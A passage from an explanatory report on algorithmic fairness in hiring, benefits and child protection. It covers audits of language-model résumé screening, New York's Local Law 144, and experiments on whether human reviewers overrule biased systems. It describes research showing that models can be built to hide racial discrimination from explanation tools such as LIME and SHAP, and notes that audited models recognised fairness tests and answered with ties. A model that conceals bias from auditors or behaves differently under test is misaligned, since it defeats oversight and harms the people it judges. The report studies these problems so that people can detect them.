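Daish and colleagues did consider the unequal numbers of decisions. They say they ran a simulation on synthetic data before the experiment and found the variability from their design "to be non-significant". They give no figures, and the statement is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above.

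Another of their findings has a similar weakness. Among the candidates each participant denied parole, the average share who had reoffended rose from 45% to 53% and then 63%. But half of the candidates had reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so most of the denials, taken together, must have been correct in every condition. The 45% probably comes from averaging over participants, including some who denied parole to very few of the eight candidates, or to none.

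A fair test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition. The researchers could also reanalyse their existing data by drawing four decisions about Black candidates and four about White ones at random from each condition, calculating the gaps, and repeating this many times. If the chart helped, the gap would still be smaller with it. They could also compare charts within the last condition, since half of them showed a strongly biased AI and half a mildly biased one. If the charts helped, people should have departed from the advice more often when the chart showed strong bias. Overall, people followed the advice 57% of the time with the charts and 59% without them, a difference that was not significant.

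The experiment therefore does not settle whether such charts make people fairer. Participants rated the system easier to use with advice alone (73 out of 100) than with the chart (65). Even after watching a video that explained the chart, they identified the direction of the bias correctly only 60% of the time.

### Explanations that hide bias

The explanations discussed so far have at least described their models accurately. Tools such as LIME and SHAP can explain a model from the outside by feeding it altered copies of a file and measuring how the score changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could build a model that discriminates against real people by race while these tools produce innocent-looking explanations of it.

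Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the result in *SHLIME* and found that some combinations of the two tools detect bias much better than either alone. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes a method that resisted certain attacks. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that bias can still be hidden even when outsiders can see a model's predictions, if auditors rely on explanations made afterwards instead of inspecting the model.

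A benefits office can partly protect itself against a supplier whose explanations hide discrimination by comparing approval rates between groups, if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. The explanations may conceal the discrimination, but it still affects who is approved. It is harder to tell a dishonest explanation from a poor one, because honest methods can also mislead. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), several explanations are often possible for the same result, different methods may disagree, and none is guaranteed to match what the model does.

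### Models that people can read

One response is to replace models that need a separate explanation with inherently interpretable ones, which people can understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop explaining black-box machine learning models for high-stakes decisions* (2019), which *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) cites. Interpretable models include the lender's points table and a short list of rules such as "refuse if savings exceed the limit".

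The case for readable models is strong where bias is explicit. Anyone who read the rule in the bar exam model would have rejected it at once, but the participants saw only its predictions and some reassuring charts. With a readable model, a supplier also has no separate explanation to falsify, and a caseworker who disagrees with a rule can say exactly which one.

These models may be less accurate. Kaufman and colleagues note that they often miss complicated interactions between inputs, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that adapting a problem to suit explainable methods can lose information. A complex model may still not do better, so the benefits office could train both kinds on the same files and compare how many families each wrongly refuses in rechecked cases.

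An interpretable model does not solve the problem of proxies. Goyal and colleagues used a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the lender adds up points. Their charts showed the actual weights, but participants still did not notice that the women's colleges were a proxy for gender. Duke Power's diploma rule was even simpler, but nobody could recognise it as unfair from its wording alone.

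## Comparing a decision with similar decisions

People could see the effect of Duke Power's diploma rule only by comparing the workers it held back with those it let through. Such comparisons rest on Aristotle's idea that like cases should be treated alike. A manager who interviews one payroll clerk and turns away another should be able to name a difference between them that matters for the job.

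No two applicants are the same in every respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly sorts the attributes on a résumé into relevant and irrelevant ones for each job. A candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes and at least one more should rank higher, and two candidates with the same relevant attributes should rank equally. Fluent German is relevant to a business development post for German speakers but irrelevant to most of the other jobs in the paper. The paper takes the relevant attributes from the job advertisements, which is practical but leaves the choice to the employer. If Duke Power had listed the diploma in an advertisement, it would have counted as relevant.

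### Consistency scores and swap tests

A consistency score measures how often similar people get the same result. Software finds the applicants most like a particular applicant, say the five nearest in skills and experience, and counts how many got the same result as her. If four did, her score is 80%. The system's score is the average over all applicants.

In a swap test, an auditor changes only the protected characteristic in each application, for example by replacing "female" with "male" or the reverse, and runs it through the model again. The model passes if no result changes.

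A system can do perfectly on both and still be unfair. Suppose 200 equally skilled people apply for payroll jobs, and the employer's software rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, accepted | 60 | 95 |
| Gap, rejected | 40 | 5 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 95% |

For any one of the 40 rejected women, the five nearest matches are women with the same skills and similar gaps. The software rejected all five, so her consistency score is 100%, as is everyone else's. She also passes the swap test, because the software would have rejected a man with her gap too. Yet the selection rate for women is 63% of the rate for men.

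The consistency score depends on what the software counts as similar. If it ignored gaps, each applicant would match the other 199 equally well. A rejected applicant would share her result with 44 of them (22%) and an accepted one with 154 (77%), so the average for the same decisions would be about 65% instead of 100%. To choose between the two scores, someone has to decide whether a gap matters, and the answer may be different for a payroll clerk than for a surgeon who has not operated for six years.

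The score is also misleadingly high for employers who reject nearly everyone. If an employer accepted 5% of applicants by lottery, any two applicants would have about a 90% chance of getting the same result.

A more ambitious swap test would estimate what the rejected woman's whole career would have looked like if she had been a man, but nobody can observe that, and the estimate would depend on assumptions about why people take breaks. An easier safeguard is to also compare the real groups, as the journalists who tested Rotterdam's model did.

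A caseworker in the benefits office could be misled in the same way. If her screen showed the five most similar past applications beside each new one, an applicant with a gap in her payslips would appear next to five people with gaps who had been refused, and refusing this applicant too would seem fair.

### Finding a bias and judging it

People without technical training can find a badly treated group if a dashboard compares groups for them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested the FairAware dashboard on 35 human resources (HR) staff and 35 job seekers. It displayed results for 10,000 invented candidates, and the researchers had built biases by age, gender and language fluency into the data. The algorithm behind it suggested vacancies to job seekers rather than screening résumés, so the harm it could do was leaving someone unaware of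 a job.

The dashboard had four measures. One was the difference between a group's rate of suggestions and the average rate, and another was the ratio of the group's rate to that of the best-treated group. The others were a consistency score and a swap test. FairAware combined all four into an overall fairness score, and users could change the weight of each.

After a tutorial, participants picked the attribute they thought most important, such as age, and named the group that fared worst on it. Of the 70, 42 were right, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. HR staff did no better than job seekers. Participants who spent longer on the tasks were more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that more time would help everyone, since careful people may take longer. Successful participants were also somewhat younger, but scores on a comprehension test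 made no significant difference.

The median comprehension score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after them. Scores may have been low partly because most of the marks concerned FairAware's overall score, which nobody had seen before that day. But the participants were also poor judges of what they knew. Their confidence correlated much more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test results (0.26). The measures are easy to mix up. Verheyden and colleagues write at one point that a high impact ratio is a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition a high ratio means that a group does nearly as well as the best-treated one.

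Users could find a bias on this dashboard just by seeing which group had the worst numbers. Judging the bias means asking why the group does worse and whether the reason is a good one. FairAware had a page for the first question, a diagram of how attributes such as gender and work experience were related, but only ten participants used it when the researchers asked them what might explain the bias they had found. No page could show whether the reason was a good one. In the payroll example, an HR officer could read off the 63% in a minute and still not know whether a career gap is a fair reason to reject a clerk.

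### Sending paired résumés to language models

Outsiders rarely see an organisation's other decisions, but if they can use its model, they can test it on similar cases they make up. For example, many employers now screen job applications with general-purpose language models. Anyone can give such a model two résumés that differ in one respect and compare the results, without seeing any training data. The method comes from field experiments such as a 2004 study that sent employers fictitious résumés.

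In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job postings, with only the name differing within each pair. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. That gap of 2.12 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large American companies. The 13 later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Only one model dates from 2023, so the audit is weak evidence about that generation, but it is good evidence that an employer can change the direction of a bias by switching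 models.

Newer models do well on tests of this kind. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and others showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. They also planted biases to check their method, which recovered the large ones well but could not reliably detect the smallest. In hiring, they could rule out an average penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four.

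An audit can also be too easy to recognise as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that differed only in the name, the models ranked them as tied every time. When asked afterwards about the purpose of such a request, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They also gave ties when only a hobby differed, so the ties may just be a response to identical text. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the candidates' qualifications also varied, which the models rarely identified as tests.

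### What can go wrong in an audit

The order of the candidates can matter as much as their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race they measured. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the opposite preference in four other models, which picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of these models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. An auditor who always lists the White candidate first could mistake either order effect for racial bias, so she has to test each pair in both orders.

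She also has to decide whether the model may call a tie. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared pairs of résumés using nine models that anyone can download. When ties were banned, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and in one comparison with résumés suggesting an Anglo background, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, far below four-fifths. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called a tie at least 94% of the time and the gap disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious. But an employer with one vacancy can't accept a tie, and if its software always lists applicants in the same order, that order may determine who gets the interview.

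A poor baseline can be equally misleading. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) altered the names or activities on résumés and compared the new scores with the originals. They report that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest bias because it scored the Asian version 0.36 lower. But it also scored the White version 0.30 lower, and all five versions were within 0.10 of one another, so most of the drop came from altering the résumé, whichever group the changes suggested. GPT-4o's preference for Asian résumés remains when the versions are compared with each other, since it raised their score by 0.29 and that of the White versions by only 0.05.

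Names are only one of many signs of who someone is. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of a bias depended on which cue the researchers used to signal the same group. These cues are hard to remove. Chen and Xiao left names off their 620 résumés and gave every candidate the same language skills, but the models still identified the ethnic background suggested by the candidates' community work and interests about three-quarters of the time. This hardly affected the scores, with a common difference between minority and Anglo résumés of less than 0.13 points out of 100.

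A model could pass every swap test by giving everyone the same score, so an audit should also check that it responds to differences that matter. Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one more relevant qualification. The models chose the better candidate between 44% and 93% of the time, depending on the model and the system that wrote the résumés. When the better candidate had three more qualifications, the range was 73% to 99%. Most of the mistakes were refusals to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker candidate if a person then reads both files. In pairs with equal qualifications and an explicit sign of race and gender, such as an award from a professional association, the models wrongly preferred White men 14% of the time and members of the other groups 24% of the time on average.

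Equal averages can also hide arbitrary treatment of individuals, because one applicant's gain can offset another's loss in the average without helping the person who lost. Roy and colleagues added surnames from India's protected castes and other surnames to identical résumés and found no significant difference overall. One model gave two applicants for the same computing job, Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, 85 points each, but when the researchers removed the same two qualifications from both résumés, Nadar's score fell to 55 and Duraisamy's to 78. They picked this example afterwards from many comparisons, and in others the difference was reversed.

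### Real applicants, and the words about them

Invented résumés cannot show how a model treats actual applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job, with the names masked. For each model, it compared the share of each racial group that scored above the median. The lowest group's share was between 64% and 81% of the highest group's. Swapping names could not have revealed these gaps, because the models saw no names.

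These gaps may not all be unfair, since the comparison did not account for differences in qualifications. The researchers also work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and its own model did best, with a ratio of 96%. To measure accuracy, they counted a candidate as a correct match if the candidate reached an interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters had seen Eightfold's scores while making those choices, its accuracy would look better than it was.

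Some employers ask a model only to summarise each résumé for a recruiter. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) compared nearly a million such summaries, varying the candidate's name. The facts stayed much the same, but the evaluative wording varied slightly with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. An audit that compares average scores could easily miss this.

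All these audits test a model with the auditor's own instructions. An employer may use different instructions, set its own threshold or combine the score with others, and only the employer or its supplier can test that system as a whole. A family refused benefits also could not test the benefits office with a second, invented application, because that could count as fraud.

### The comparator an applicant cannot find

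In discrimination law, the similar case is a comparator, someone in the same relevant circumstances as the claimant who does not share her protected characteristic and was treated better. The comparator is usually a real person, though European law also accepts a hypothetical one.

The payroll applicant has the same difficulty here as in the swap test, because the software also rejected her comparator, a man with a similar career gap. She would instead have to claim disparate impact on women as a group, for which she would need the selection rates of 60% and 95%.

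She doesn't know who else applied, what skills they had, which of them had gaps or whom the employer accepted, and her right to see the data held about her does not extend to theirs. Even if she learned that a man she knows got an interview, the employer could point to some other difference between them. The gap between 60% and 95% is wide enough that about 19 decisions on each sex would reveal it, by the formula used earlier for 60% and 50%. An applicant who could see those 38 decisions might have a case, but applicants see only their own.

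Rejected applicants cannot compare themselves with successful candidates by applying more often, because even a hundred rejections don't show who succeeded. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Jill Hughes, who brought the claim about signs of illness in the Workday case, said some rejections wrongly stated that she lacked a job's minimum requirements. She could spot that mistake from her own file, but she could not tell whether the same software had let through healthy applicants with the same record. According to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, experts think there have been few lawsuits like hers partly because many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI.

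### Pooling complaints

People who were refused can combine what they know, as the Uber drivers did through a human rights association. This can reveal a shared reason, for example if 30 people who had been ill all received letters that mentioned a gap in their payslips. But the group includes only people who were unsuccessful. To show that others fared better, it still needs the organisation's records, and usually a court or regulator to obtain them.

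The Workday case shows that it can also be hard to prove who belongs in the group. Bot Mutiny reports that members of the age group must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday now argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who have joined. An applicant can't find this out herself, because a rejection looks the same whether or not the employer had switched the feature on.

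### New York's Local Law 144

A law can instead require organisations to publish the comparison before anyone complains. New York City has done this since July 2023. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must also put a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tools.

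The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and go on using the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this a "disparate impact audit" rather than a "bias audit", the law's term, because the law requires only this one kind of measurement, and only for race and gender. An audit could detect the harm that the payroll rule does to women, but not the harm that another rule does to people who have been ill.

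A ratio based on the median can also miss large differences in who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews the ten people with the highest scores, and eight of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although almost all of those companies use software to track applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove that a company broke it. The researchers knew of no enforcement by the city.

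The audits were hard to interpret because 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes of most applicants. Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of the most successful group, which gives a ratio of 0.9, but nobody recorded the race of another 20 applicants. If all 20 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true rate is 45 out of 120 and the ratio is 0.75. If it selected them all, the ratio is 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published figures and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to come from a single group, and when they assumed instead that these people were spread across groups like everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

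Auditors did not always choose the right comparison group. The law defines the ratio so that it cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did. Employers may also use data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Where there was too little real data, the law allowed test data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which cannot show how the tool treats real people.

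Still, the law made public some disparities that people would probably not have seen otherwise. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and coverage of more protected groups. An archive would stop employers from replacing last year's audit with this year's at the same address, as some did. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

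Better audits would not help where the law does not require an audit. According to Fisher Phillips, an American law firm, Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it plays a predominant role in the decision. Employers can therefore avoid publishing audit results by making sure that human managers play that role, even if the managers see the tool's score for every applicant. State lawmakers have proposed bills to close this loophole. Until one passes, the law rests on the assumption that a manager who can depart from a score will protect applicants well enough to make the published rates unnecessary.

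## What reviewers do when they can overrule the algorithm

New York's audit law and Article 14 of the AI Act both rely on people to overrule an algorithm when it is unfair. To correct an unfair recommendation, a reviewer normally has to notice the problem and then act on it, and people can fail at either step. A caseworker may never realise that her office's model marks down people who have been ill, or she may know and sign the refusals anyway, because she thinks the model is right on average or because her manager wants fewer approvals.

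### Following, ignoring and choosing

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads people to overlook problems that the system failed to flag and to act on its bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers have found the bias in aviation and, more recently, in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the design of the screen and whether people expect to answer for the result. Complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely more on the machine, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). *Computer Says No* (2021) says that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly.

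Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore advice that would have improved the decision. It can also make decisions less fair. A well-designed model may recommend approving applicants whom a prejudiced caseworker would refuse, but this helps them only if she follows the recommendation.

Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits one's own view. Suppose a model correctly recommends approving 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 600 of 1,000 from group B. The caseworker believes that people from B exaggerate their hardship. She accepts every recommendation except that she refuses 60 of the 600 people from B whom the model would approve. The office therefore approves 600 people from A and 540 from B. The caseworker has agreed with the model in 1,940 of 2,000 cases, or 97%, so a manager who looked only at that figure might suspect her of automation bias.

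### The European Commission's experiment

The largest test of whether professionals overrule a discriminatory system comes from the European Commission's research centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to.

The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up sets of numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The discriminatory kind used gender and nationality as inputs, along with age, education, income and an "interview score" for motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

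The 1,411 professionals then each judged 12 pairs of applicants. A group of 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the discriminatory one. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly, and bankers earned more if their borrower had paid back more. Before judging any pairs, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred.

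Participants had little to detect, because the researchers told those with the discriminatory system that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants also saw a table showing that the system favored men and, less strongly, Germans. In every pair, each applicant's gender and nationality were graded separately on a five-step scale from "−−" to "++", next to an overall grade. The researchers screened out about a third of the people who started the survey because they failed comprehension questions.

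The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but not very often. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Following the system in one pair out of ten and choosing at random in the other nine would give the same result. Afterwards, people who had used the discriminatory system rated it no less fair than users of the other system rated theirs.

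Ignoring the advice cost them money, as the table shows.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: average repayment from chosen applicants, in points | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bankers: repayment if they had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| HR staff: average correct sums by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| HR staff: correct sums if they had always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

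The benefit of following the AI is probably exaggerated because the models were trained on the same 528 applicants they graded. Still, the discriminatory system offered the larger reward, so a professional who wanted to maximize earnings had a reason to follow it despite the warning.

The advice had a modest effect on who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. In a pair that differed only in gender, the woman had roughly a 54% chance of being chosen. This preference disappeared with the fair system. A shorter paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the discriminatory system turned the preference into discrimination against women. The longer report describes the overall effect more mildly, as less discrimination against men, and reports a reversal only among male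 professionals.

The discriminatory system also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair system did not change the German professionals' preference for German applicants. The researchers had expected that people might trust a fair system more, but the system gave a German banker no indication that his preference was mistaken.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the discriminatory one more often when it agreed with them. The evidence for this selective adherence is mixed. They write in one passage of the longer report that the discriminatory grades on nationality had more effect on Italians, and in another that they had more effect on Germans. People who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, but by about the same margin with or without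 AI. This looks more like people keeping their own preferences while the AI slightly influences their choices than like people choosing which advice to take.

### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and showed them how the recommendations had come about. Several said they would go along with a discriminatory recommendation if it matched their employer's strategy. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others said they would follow company policy even if they had doubts.

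These interviews may explain why the warning made so little difference. The professionals saw their job as representing the employer, and nobody had told them that the employer wanted them to overrule a discriminatory grade. They also rated both systems as equally fair, which suggests that some did not consider it unfair to use gender when it predicted performance. In that case, showing them more of the algorithm would not have changed their decisions.

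Thirteen volunteers cannot represent 1,411 people, however, and the experiment differs from office work in several ways. Participants never learned whether their choices had turned out well, so they could not find out whether the system deserved more trust. HR staff complained that an applicant's income was irrelevant to hiring, and some participants wanted a résumé. By design, the professionals had only the six facts that the discriminatory system had, whereas in a real office they might have known something it did not.

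### Copying a biased recommender

Participants in another study followed a biased system much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans to screen résumés online for 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control how biased they were, and told participants only that the study was testing whether the AI's choices resembled people's and saved time.

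Since participants had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to favour one race by two to one. The table shows how often they favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
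| Always White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants treated the groups about equally for high-status jobs. With a moderately biased system, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. They departed noticeably from the system only when its bias was extreme, and even then they followed it about nine times in ten.

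Even a participant who followed the AI completely had to pick a third person, who belonged to the other group, so the 90% is not the share of chosen candidates who were White. On these figures, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the other two about 55%, a ratio of 0.58, which is well below four-fifths.

Disliking the recommendations only partly protected participants from the system's bias. When the system always recommended non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they had been without AI. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 points when the bias matched a familiar American stereotype, such as favouring White candidates for high-status jobs, but by 49 points when it went against the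 stereotype. They may have been watching only for the unfairness they expected.

Awareness of bias can help, though. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people who noticed that a system was biased between German and Turkish candidates relied on it less. In their own experiment, selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype rose by up to 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, but none of the detailed comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

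### Why the two experiments differ

The most obvious difference is in the candidates. Wilson and colleagues matched the four suitable candidates for quality, so participants could let the AI decide between them without accepting a weaker one. The Commission's pairs differed in education, age and income, and the professionals had just written down what they thought of each, so they had their own reasons to choose one applicant over the other.

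Time probably mattered as well. Reading five résumés in four minutes is hard, and following a recommendation is easier. The professionals had to compare only six facts about each applicant, which takes seconds. Their job experience may also have made them more confident in their own judgement.

The warning about bias probably explains little of the difference. If it had put people off the discriminatory system, they should have followed the fair one more often, and they did not. But the experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can tell from them how much each difference contributed.

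An overworked caseworker with forty similar files is in much the same position as Wilson and colleagues' participants, while one with firm views and time to spare is more like the professionals. Both patterns could therefore occur in the benefits office on the same day, with staff copying the model on files they have no opinion about and ignoring it on the others.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

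The best-known evidence that reviewers can reduce unfairness comes from child protection. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, the tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Call screeners see the score and, with their supervisors, decide whether to send an investigator.

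Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of these decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They estimated that if the tool had decided alone, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. With the workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. The main findings held when the researchers repeated the work with updated data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

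The screeners had information that the tool lacked. The score is based on public records, such as earlier reports, jail records and the use of public services, and not on what the caller has just said. It can therefore be high when a neighbour reports a child without a coat, if the family has a long history in the county's files, or low when a teacher reports bruises, if the family has none. The screener hears the allegation and can ask about it. Families that rely on public services also leave more records than families that pay for help privately, and some screeners said that they allowed for such limits in the tool.

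Workers could also recognise some wrong scores. A technical fault caused the tool to show miscalculated scores for some children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score shown was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Workers with automation bias would have followed the wrong scores as readily as the right ones.

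These workers could reduce the disparity without seeing a pattern across thousands of cases. They asked whether each child was in danger, and because the tool's errors disproportionately affected Black families, correcting individual errors narrowed the gap. By contrast, the Commission's professionals knew about the pattern from the start but had no extra facts about any applicant to help them correct it.

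The 20-point gap in the Allegheny result is simulated, because the county never let the tool decide alone, and its size depends on which scores the researchers counted as a decision to investigate. A gap of 9 points remained when call screeners made the decisions. The smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since the right gap depends on how many children in each group were in danger. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the tool made decisions more complicated and left the call screeners to mitigate its biases.

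### When the algorithm corrects the workers

A later field experiment found that an algorithm can also reduce disparities in people's decisions. In *Better Together?* (2025), some American child-protection workers received an algorithm's risk scores. Among children the algorithm rated low-risk, workers had been investigating Black children disproportionately often, and access to the scores reduced this disparity. The researchers suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children, when they might otherwise have relied on a stereotype. Conversations with the workers also suggested that they wanted more equal treatment.

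That attitude may matter, because a worker who wants to treat families equally can use a low score as a reason to leave a Black family alone, while a worker who distrusts Black families can dismiss the same score as a mistake. The researchers call for tests of whether the effect holds among workers with different beliefs or training.

Together, the two studies make it hard to say in general whether people or algorithms should make the final decision. In Allegheny County, the workers contributed information about calls that the tool lacked. In the later experiment, the tool provided a comparison with other children, which workers don't have when they handle one call at a time. Unfairness shrank in both cases because one side had relevant information that the other lacked and the workers were free to use it.

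### Targets that take the power away

An organisation can formally allow reviewers to overrule an algorithm but penalise them for doing so. In November 2023 the American health news site STAT reported on nH Predict, a program that forecasts how many days an older patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, employed case managers who worked with these patients and could see how they were recovering. According to STAT, the company set them a target of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast and later narrowed it to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

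For a forecast of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Even if a manager has to meet the target only on average, she has little room. If she has 50 patients with a forecast of 17 days each, or 850 days in total, she can allow eight and a half extra days among all of them. If one patient falls and needs ten more days, she must send others home early, whatever their condition.

UnitedHealth says that the program does not make coverage decisions and is only a guide to the care a patient may need. Families of patients sued the company, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let their contract claims go ahead but dismissed others. The company's defence and the employees' account could both be technically true, since employees may formally make the decisions but have no real choice if they must stay within 1% of the program's prediction.

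Speed targets can have the same effect even when they don't refer to the algorithm. Suppose a caseworker takes 20 minutes to read a file and agree with the model, but an hour to overrule it, because she has to phone the applicant, write a justification and get a supervisor's signature. If she must finish 22 files in an eight-hour day, she has time for only one override. If she finds three wrong refusals that day, she has to let two of them stand or miss her target. Robodebt's targets put staff in a similar position.

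Reviewers should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions", according to *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), a summary of EDPS guidance by the law firm Fox Rothschild. A regulator could test this by asking what happened to the employees who overruled the system most often in the past year. If they were promoted at the same rate as their colleagues, reviewers can probably overrule the system without being punished for it.

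### The case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known argument against laws that rely on human reviewers. It surveys 41 policies from around the world that require people to oversee government algorithms. It finds that the policies assume people can do this, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot.

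Green argues that requiring human oversight can then do harm. An agency that wants to buy a doubtful algorithm can reassure the public by pointing to the official who will check each result. The agency and the vendor avoid answering for the algorithm itself, since they can blame the official for failing to catch any mistake. Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review the justification.

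The Allegheny evidence partly answers Green, because workers there did reduce a disparity. But it does not refute Green's objection to assuming that oversight works without checking that it does. Researchers know that oversight helped in Allegheny County because they could compare four years of scores and decisions. Few offices that rely on reviewers have allowed such a comparison.

Others reply that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act with almost the same title as the field experiment, distinguishes three links between oversight and fairness: people can correct bias and error, be held accountable where a machine cannot, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The article finds that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice.

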